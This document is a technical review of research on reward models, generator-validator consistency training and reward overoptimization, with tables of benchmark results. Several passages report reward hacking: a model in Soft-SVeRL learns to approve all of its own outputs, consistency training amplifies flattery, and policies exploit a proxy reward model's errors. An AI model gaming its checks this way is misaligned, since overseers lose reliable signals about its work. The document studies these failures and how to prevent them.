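A loss on the verdict alone rewards such lucky guesses, so several research groups have added the quality of the explanation to the objective. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies two rewards,

R = R_rationale · R_outcome,

where R_outcome is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. R_rationale measures how well the judge's list of reasons matches a human's, with more credit for matches near the top. If the human gave three reasons and the judge matched two of them, in first and third place, R_rationale is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the reasons. *R-Align* (2026) is stricter and gives a reward of 1 only if the choice is right and a second model approves the explanation.

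Both methods need reference explanations, which are expensive to collect. *ConsistRM* (2026) avoids them by training a judge on agreement among its own verdicts and critiques. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead check whether each explanation is valid and supports its verdict. When several explanations lead to the same correct verdict, they train the judge to prefer the better-argued one. They report that their judge is more accurate than strong judges of the same kind on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that its explanations are better.

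## Experiments that train away the inconsistency directly

The auxiliary losses discussed so far aim at better scores, so any effect on the agreement between generator and validator would be a by-product. Several research groups have instead trained models directly for agreement. This usually increases agreement, often by a lot. The effect on accuracy is less predictable, and in some experiments the model got worse at generating, validating, or both.

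### Keeping only the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues, whose benchmark randomizes the requests and the order of options, also proposed a simple remedy called consistency fine-tuning. It needs prompts but no correct answers:

1. The model answers each prompt as generator and then judges its answer as validator.
2. The researchers discard every pair in which the two roles disagree.
3. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining pairs, using the language-modelling loss on both the answers and the verdicts.
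4. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of pairs, and the process repeats from step 2.

They applied this to Alpaca-30B on their six tasks. As a control, they also fine-tuned the model on all its pairs. The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Training | Consistency | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| All pairs, unfiltered | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
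| Agreeing pairs, round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Agreeing pairs, round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Agreeing pairs, round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

The starting point is higher than the original benchmark's 59.9%, mainly because the model reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks this time. The paper's abstract gives average accuracy gains of 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator, while its main text gives 14% and 8.5%. Its results for individual tasks imply gains of 13.6 and 8.3 points after two rounds, and 10.0 and 8.5 after three. More than half of the generator's gain after two rounds comes from one task, prompt prioritization, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 85.5%.

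Training on unfiltered data had almost no effect, so the benefit comes from the filter. Filtering for agreement can select correct answers without labels. On arithmetic, 66% of Alpaca-30B's answers and 72% of its verdicts were right. If its mistakes in answering and in judging were unrelated, the validator would accept about 48 of every 66 right answers and 10 of every 34 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers would be right. Li and colleagues found the same percentage in the filtered data.

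The filter fails when the generator and validator make the same mistakes. If the validator accepted 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, only 67% of the remaining answers would be right, hardly better than before filtering.

Training on agreeing pairs also helps only one role if the other is much stronger. The pairs then mostly reflect what the stronger role could already do, so only the weaker one can learn from them. Li and colleagues give this explanation for trivia and style transfer. In style transfer, validator accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% over three rounds, while generator accuracy went from 89.2% to 88.4%.

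With the smaller Alpaca-7B, filtering raised the share of correct arithmetic answers only from 39.3% to 42.7%, because just 40% of the model's judgments of its own answers were right. After training, the model's consistency on arithmetic rose from 50.4% to 86.4%, but its generator accuracy fell from 39.3% to 36.9%. On trivia, the generator lost 12 points while the validator gained 15.

### Agreement on wrong answers

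In planning arithmetic, consistency and accuracy can differ widely even for the larger model. The generator must make either a correct or an incorrect change to an equation, depending on the prompt. Breaking an equation is easy, so a perfect validator would agree with nearly all the deliberately wrong answers. When the generator was supposed to make a correct change, the validator would agree only as often as the generator got it right. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, a perfect validator should produce a consistency halfway between the generator's accuracy and 100%.

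| Round | Generator accuracy | Consistency expected with a perfect validator | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 72% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 63.1% | 82% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 81% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 74% | 97.0% |

The first round looks like real progress, since consistency rose by about as much as the improvement in the answers would explain. In the next two rounds, consistency rose to 97% while the answers got worse, so the validator must have approved many answers that the accuracy measure counted as wrong. Perhaps it had learned to accept false equations, or the generator may have changed more than one number, which broke a rule that the validator's prompt doesn't mention. The validator's measured accuracy stayed above 95% throughout, but that test used wrong answers written by another model.

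Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent when its answer and its judgment of that answer are both wrong, and they recommend reporting consistency and correctness together. They also found that most of the accuracy gain came in the first round, which suggests stopping early.

The learned consistency carried over to some new material. Training on one set of trivia questions raised consistency on another set from 71.4% to 86.1%, and consistency on writing styles absent from training rose from 65.9% to 87.1%. The gain depended more on the form of the question. Training raised consistency from 79.9% to 96.4% when the trivia validator chose between two answers, but only from 51.3% to 54.5% when it judged a single answer true or false.

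### Teaching the validator to rank like the generator

Filtering uses only yes-or-no agreement. *RankAlign*, the 2025 paper that measured consistency as a correlation over all candidate answers, also introduced a training method of the same name. It takes two question-answer pairs to which the generator gives clearly different probabilities. It then trains the validator to give a stronger "yes" to the pair with the higher probability:

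L = −log σ( β · [log P(yes | pair w) − log P(yes | pair l)] ),

where w is the pair that the generator considers more probable, l is the other one, and β is a constant. This is the preference loss with log P(yes) as the score and the generator's ranking in place of a human preference.

In the earlier examples, Gemma-2-2B was more likely, when completing a sentence, to call olives fruit than to call a poodle a mammal. Training would therefore push the validator to be more likely to answer "yes" for olives than for poodles, although both statements are true.

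Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, using the validator's ranking to train the generator. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. Correlations cover all candidates in the first two tasks and only correct ones in the last two. Generator accuracy is the share of candidates classified correctly by checking whether they are among the model's 100 most likely answers.

| Task | Correlation before | RankAlign | Reverse | Generator accuracy before | RankAlign | Reverse |
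|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category naming | 76.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 83.7% | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| Word substitution | 58.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 77.7% | 51.1% | 79.3% |
| Last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 11.3 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 88.6% | 44.5% | 71.6% |

RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across all models and tasks. The abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%, which is a different quantity. For example, the correlation in category naming rose 17.8 points, from 76.4 to 94.2, which closed about three quarters of the gap to a perfect correlation.

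Rodriguez and colleagues call the drop in accuracy mild. It was mild on category naming, and the two Llama models they tested also kept most of their generator accuracy on trivia and last words. But on trivia, Gemma-2-2B's generator accuracy halved, and the share of correct answers its validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The loss uses only the validator's prompts, but the generator has the same weights, and the loss includes nothing to preserve the generator's answers. Like the ordinary preference loss, this loss also doesn't constrain the level of the scores, so the validator can become stricter or more lenient overall.

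The researchers suggest that the reverse direction did worse because the generator's probabilities are better calibrated. A language model learns these probabilities in pretraining, but its ability to judge comes largely from later training, which can harm calibration. Word frequency may also explain the result. A validator can learn to give common answers a stronger "yes", but a generator that had to match the validator's ranking would need to make rare correct answers as probable as common ones. If so, part of RankAlign's success comes from teaching the validator a bias towards common answers.

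The improvement extended to new prompts and new words. With unfamiliar wordings of the category questions, correlations rose by 12 to 23 points, compared with 18 for the wording used in training. The improvement did not transfer reliably between tasks. Training Gemma-2-2B on category naming raised its correlation on trivia by 19.7 points, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on category naming by 20.3 points.

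### Teaching the generator to rank like the validator

The follow-up paper from 2026 returns to the reverse direction, this time with the correction for frequency that its theorem supports. The method, called FLORA, takes two candidate answers to the same prompt. The validator's verdicts decide which is the better one, y⁺, and which the worse one, y⁻, and FLORA ignores pairs on which the verdicts are too close. The generator then learns from

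L = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) + λ_G · L_answers + λ_V · L_verdicts.

Here s is the frequency-corrected generator score, in either its unconditional or its wrong-answer version. L_answers is the language-modelling loss on answers labelled correct, and L_verdicts is the same loss on the correct "yes" or "no" for labelled answers. When the labels are known, FLORA also skips pairs in which the validator's ranking would push a correct answer down or a wrong one up. It therefore relies partly on outside information about what is correct, unlike consistency fine-tuning.

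Rodriguez and colleagues compared it with plain fine-tuning, which uses only the last two terms, and with versions of the two earlier methods. They scored every model with whichever frequency correction suited the task best. The first table gives the generator's AUROC.

| Method | IFEval, Gemma-2-9b-it | IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b-it | HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B |
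|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.2 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 81.2 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.4 | 73.1 | 84.5 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 58.7 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 92.6 | 85.3 | 80.1 |
| RankAlign | 74.9 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 88.2 |
| FLORA, unconditional correction | 85.1 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| FLORA, wrong-answer correction | 60.8 | 66.0 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 88.2 |

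The second gives the correlation between the corrected generator score and the validator log-odds.

| Method | IFEval, Gemma-2-9b-it | IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b-it | HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.5 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 30.4 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.5 | 24.1 | 28.5 | 56.3 | 64.0 | 48.6 |
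| Consistency fine-tuning | 0.8 | 22.4 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 56.6 |
| RankAlign | 29.9 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| FLORA, unconditional correction | 62.8 | 43.3 | 66.8 | 58.9 | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| FLORA, wrong-answer correction | 34.4 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 69.4 |

FLORA's clearest successes are on IFEval with Gemma-2-9b-it, where the correlation rose from 35.5 to 62.8, and on HumanEval with Gemma-4-31b-it, where it rose from 22.4 to 76.3. But on HumanEval with Qwen-3.5-9B, plain fine-tuning had the best AUROC (94.1, against 88.9 for the better version of FLORA), and RankAlign had a slightly higher correlation. RankAlign also led narrowly on correlation in both category settings.

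Choosing the right version matters a great deal, and a developer would need labelled data to do it. With the wrong-answer correction, the AUROC of Gemma-2-9b-it on IFEval fell to 60.8, well below its level before training.

The frequency correction during training contributed less than one might expect from these gains. Removing it from training but keeping it for scoring lowered the correlation on IFEval only from 62.8 to 61.1, and the AUROC from 85.1 to 78.5. On HumanEval, the correlation fell from 76.3 to 60.2. The validator mostly kept or improved its accuracy. On HumanEval, the accuracy of Gemma-4-31b-it's verdicts rose from 71.4% to 85.8% or 88.3%, depending on the version, though consistency fine-tuning also raised it to 88.2%. On category examples, validator accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

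All these figures measure how models score fixed sets of candidates, often written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show any improvement in the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step. Ranking unlikely candidates better may leave that answer unchanged. They did not show a gain in sampled answers either, so someone using the trained model as a chatbot might not notice a difference.

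### Training a model to check its own answers

A model can also learn to judge whether its own answers are correct without being trained to agree with itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models this way on mathematics problems with known answers. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to every problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight attempts failed and selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The model then judged these solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts.

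They compared this with rewarding correct solutions and with three ways of combining the two. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Checking first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
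| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Their solutions were also shorter. For the largest model, they averaged 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that recognizes its errors can correct them in time and skip pointless checks.

Mixing both goals in every step is the closest of the three combinations to adding an auxiliary loss, and it helped the least. Compared with training on solving alone, it raised scores by 0.9 points with the smallest model and lowered them by 1.7 with the largest. Alternating between the goals raised scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. According to Chen and colleagues, the generation objective tends to dominate when both are trained in the same step. However, the differences are small, and some benchmarks have only 30 problems.

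Training the smaller models to solve problems barely improved their ability to check solutions. The smallest model judged a DeepSeek model's solutions correctly 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to check. The largest model did about equally well after either kind of training, with 68.8% after learning to solve and 69.5% after learning to check.

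Chen and colleagues didn't measure consistency, and their method could well reduce it, because a model that solves 22% of its problems and judges perfectly will reject 78% of its own answers. Those rejections are still useful for choosing among several answers. When the smallest model solved each problem 32 times, accuracy on one benchmark was 25.8% with a simple majority vote and 27.2% when the model's verdicts helped decide.

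Training a model to judge answers seems to work better when the answers are its latest ones. *V1* (2026) trained a model to write programs and, at the same time, to compare them for correctness. The model did better on every benchmark when it compared programs from the current stage of training than when it compared programs the original model had written beforehand.

### A judge that learns from its own verdicts

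*ConsistRM* applies the idea of self-agreement to a reward model that writes a critique and then picks the better of two answers. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair, each scored −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the new label favours the second answer even though most current verdicts favour the first.

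A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, there is no reward. A matching verdict earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

Averaged over five benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B as a judge from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning on human labels raised it to 72.5%, and using labels from a simple majority vote raised it to 71.7%. Without the memory of past labels, accuracy fell to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model's. Training only on the model's current labels apparently reinforces its temporary errors, which the older labels help limit.

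The judge also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. On two benchmarks that count a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels.

The training data depended on human labels, although the paper describes the method as free of human annotation. The researchers used the labels to remove every pair on which all eight verdicts were already correct. This left the harder pairs, where learning may be more effective. The experiment shows that agreement between a judge's own verdicts can improve a reward model, but the judge never assesses answers that it wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would accept more of its own answers.

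### The case for optimizing consistency, and the objection

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. They point out that ordinary training evaluates each answer separately, although some faults show up only when one compares several answers. A flattering model may give a reasonable-looking answer to each user, and only a comparison reveals that its answers follow the users' opinions. They propose to maximise

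(usual training objective) + λ · (average of φ),

where φ is 0 if a group of related answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't. In form, this is an auxiliary loss. Agreement between generator and validator is one of many relations that φ could express.

Their main practical argument is that consistency is often easy to check. Noticing that two answers contradict each other doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a language model can do much of the checking. They also argue that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour would be easier to audit, which could justify some loss of accuracy.

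The obvious objection is that φ is also 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig found an association between consistency and clinical errors, which is weak evidence that this matters in practice, and the planning arithmetic results show something similar during training. Pres and colleagues concede that training can lead to degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never makes a claim it could contradict. They also cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified flattery in models built to study the problem. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they therefore recommend combining consistency with an objective that rewards helpful answers, or limiting how much training can change the model.

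Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed such a failure in *Soft-SVeRL*. They turned each instruction into a checklist, had the model judge its own response on every item, and used the share of approved items as the reward. A response that meets two of three requirements should earn 2/3. The model can raise this to 1 by meeting the third requirement or by learning to approve everything. Without safeguards, it drifted towards approving everything. Its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose.

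A separate, fixed validator removes this shortcut, because training the generator can't change how the validator judges. When the two share weights, Dash and colleagues keep training the validator on examples with known labels and add a penalty for approving everything. Their result suggests a risk for any method that makes one network both write and judge, because the network can reach agreement by changing its verdicts instead of improving its answers.

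Self-generated labels don't always lead to such a collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies models that treat the majority vote among their own answers as correct. Many of these labels are wrong, but their errors partly cancel out when training averages over many problems, so the updates can resemble those from true labels. Models trained on true labels still had more accurate majority votes on new problems. Training on self-generated labels mainly made a model more likely to give its majority answer in a single attempt.

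That improves reliability, but the improvement comes from what the model could already do. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a model's own capability limits what it can gain from its own evaluations, and trains several models together so that each can learn from stronger verifiers. If a model generates a wrong answer and also judges it correct, making generation and judgment agree can't correct the error, and a label or another model has to supply the missing information.

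### The missing test of an auxiliary loss

None of these experiments tests whether adding an auxiliary loss to a reward model makes its judgments more consistent with the answers it generates, and no published study seems to have measured this. The evidence that joint training reduces the inconsistency is therefore indirect.

In the FLORA experiments, a plain fine-tuning baseline trained one network to write correct answers and to give correct verdicts, with no loss term for agreement between them. The correlation between the two roles rose in five of six settings, by 8.4 points on average over all six. FLORA's loss does target agreement, and the better version of FLORA in each setting raised the correlation by 32.5 points on average.

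The corresponding baseline in *RankAlign* is less encouraging. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to write correct answers and to reply "yes" to them. In category naming, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 86.7 over all candidates but fell from 54.8 to 40.0 among the correct ones. When the test used only words absent from training, the correlation among correct answers fell from 53.0 to 4.0. Joint training separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly in both writing and judging, but it weakened the agreement between the two on how to rank the correct answers. On the other three tasks, the correlation changed by no more than four points.

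Unlike a reward model with an auxiliary loss, these baselines use validators that give their verdicts in words rather than through a reward head. They also are not compared with a model trained only on the verdicts, so we cannot tell whether learning to write the answers contributed to the agreement.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. Zhang and colleagues already trained generative verifiers with and without the loss on writing solutions, so each verifier would only have to judge its own solutions. For a network with a reward head, such as GRM, researchers could correlate the head's scores with the frequency-corrected generator scores for the same candidates, with and without the language-modelling loss. They would also need to report accuracy at both generating and judging, since agreement can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient.

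## Tests under selection and reinforcement learning

A reward model can be accurate on fixed pairs and still work badly in practice, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor the answers it scores highest, including those it overrates. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. This will hardly affect its accuracy on held-out pairs, but drawing a thousand answers to a prompt gives a 63% chance of getting at least one that it badly overrates.

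Ordinary random error can't fully explain the damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. On average,

gain in quality = gain in score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real, so choosing higher-scoring answers always improves quality. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as being larger among the highest-scoring answers.

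### The gold-model test

Tracking true quality during optimization would take very many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues designed a synthetic test that other researchers have since adopted. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of answers. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels, then use it to select answers or to train the language model that writes them. They record both reward models' scores as the optimization gets stronger. In the original test, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

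To measure the strength of optimization, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For best-of-n, it follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers it has the density n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, or log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so

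KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 405, this is 6.00 − 1.00, or about 5. It is zero for a single answer, about 1.8 for 16 answers, and reaches 10 at about 60,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), so a proxy with a smaller β can be optimized further before the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score. Training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference, but using four times as much data helped substantially. An auxiliary loss adds no preference data, so this test can show whether the loss makes better use of the existing pairs.

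### GRM under selection and training

Yang and colleagues ran the test on GRM, their reward model with a text-prediction loss. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and trained proxies based on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, Gemma-2B wrote up to 405 answers and the proxies chose among them.

With the 7B proxies, the average gold score rose by about 1.5 when GRM chose the answers and by 0.5 when an ordinary reward model did. For some ordinary reward models, the gold score of the chosen answers levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, or about 150 answers. With GRM, it was still rising at 405 answers. Ensembles and margins also helped, but less than GRM.

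The difference was clearer under PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues used the proxies to train Gemma-2B. With GRM, both the proxy and gold scores rose, while with the other methods the proxy scores rose but the gold scores began to fall early in training. In one example, a model trained against the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models answered a question about flying a kite by repeating the same few words, which suggests that an ensemble gives little protection when its members share an error.

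Yang and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels at random. The other methods mostly overoptimized more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and dropped little afterwards. Random flips are easier to deal with than many human errors because they partly cancel out, whereas a labeler who always prefers longer answers makes the same error repeatedly.

Label smoothing improved accuracy on RewardBench with Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, but its gold score fell rapidly under both best-of-n and PPO. The comparison isn't exact, because the proxies in the gold-model test had different training data. Still, it suggests that two methods can both improve accuracy but produce reward models that differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them.

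Yang and colleagues ran PPO without the usual KL penalty, which probably made the other methods look worse than they would in normal use. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, so using it might have kept the gold scores from falling far. GRM also seems to have used its default two-layer head, so the text-prediction loss may not account for its whole advantage.

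### What a gold model can miss

Yang and colleagues' gold model was a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' prompts and answers. If training on this data led the gold model to favor long answers, a proxy that learned the same preference would appear to be right. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange answers that reinforcement learning produces, since its training data contained few of them. The test can therefore show that GRM recovers the gold model's preferences better than other methods do, but not that people would prefer the resulting answers.

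In a separate check that partly addresses this, GPT-4o compared how models trained with GRM and models trained with the ordinary reward model answered 100 prompts. With 2B reward models, it preferred the GRM-trained model's answer 68% of the time and the other model's 27% of the time. With 7B reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%. These differences are too large to be chance, although GPT-4o has its own biases. If the comparison used models from the end of training, stopping the ordinary run earlier might have narrowed the gap.

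In mathematics, researchers can measure correctness directly, so they don't need a gold model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that they solved more problems when their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400. Accuracy fell beyond that, and they suggested that the search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Their standard verifier was already trained with a language-modelling loss, so such a loss doesn't entirely prevent overoptimization. Yang and colleagues stopped at 405 answers, close to that turning point, and GRM's gold score might also have fallen if they had continued.

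There is a hint of this in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, who added to GRM a loss for consistent scores within an answer. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct in their test on mathematics problems, for each number of solutions to choose from.

| Solutions to choose from | Llama-3-8B, GRM | Llama-3-8B, with consistency loss | Mistral-7B, GRM | Mistral-7B, with consistency loss |
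|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 47.2% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 49.2% | 51.2% | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| 16 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 14.0% |

When choosing among Llama's solutions, GRM did worse with 16 candidates than with 8, and slightly worse than with 2. The consistency loss prevented most of this drop. With Mistral's solutions, GRM kept improving as the number of candidates grew, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

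Zhou and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with each of the two reward models, one trained with the consistency loss and one without. The reward model picked the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, and the policy was trained on these pairs with DPO. This isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the reward model never scores answers from the changing policy. A different gold model gave the policy's answers an average score of 0.678 with the consistency loss and 0.676 without it. In direct comparisons, the policy trained using the loss won 50.6% and lost 47.3%. The loss had made the reward model more accurate on RewardBench, but on about 500 prompts, a difference this small between the policies could easily be chance.

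### How well accuracy predicts usefulness

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined this relationship with many more reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right and three wrong answers, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers scored 113 reward models on it, then had each model choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two results was 0.87.

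Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO had reached. This held only when the reward model and the policy had the same lineage. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different version of Llama, and these often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after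 reinforcement learning.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between scores. If a policy writes two answers equally often and they score 0.51 and 0.49, it gets almost no signal about which to prefer, even if the order is right. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean across the policy's answers to a prompt. The variance is 0.0001 in this example, but it would be 0.16 if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1.

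They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result also helps explain why lineage matters, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

To test the theory, they trained five proxies for Pythia-2.8B, varying the share of training pairs written by the policy itself. They made a sixth by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt.

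| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
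| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect ranking but shrunken scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model directly. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so accuracy still affects how far optimization can go.

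Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold score after one pass, while accuracy on other answers had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial sixth model. In two similar experiments with a smaller policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.41 and 0.26, so variance alone doesn't reliably predict the rise either.

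Razin and colleagues also tested two public GRM models and two other reward models. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each reward model raised the gold score of six policies. From left to right, their RewardBench scores were 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
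| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A GRM model came first for five of the six policies, though the differences in the last row are within the margin of error. RewardBench scores partly predicted these results, since the model with the highest score came first four times. But the best reward model depended on both the policy and the training algorithm. When the researchers trained Pythia-1B with another algorithm, GRPO, the model with the highest RewardBench score gave the smallest improvement of the four, 0.067.

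RM-Gemma-2B shows the harm of low accuracy. Its own score for Llama-3.2-3B rose by 0.870, twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's score did, but the gold score rose less. These results are encouraging for GRM, but they don't isolate the effect of the text-prediction loss, because the four reward models also differ in base model and training data.

### More data and newer models

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reported a larger gold-model test with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, based on Qwen3, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score reached with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional,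 doubling the peak reached with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were wrong, although log M without the square root often fitted almost as well.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ · √(2 · log N). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

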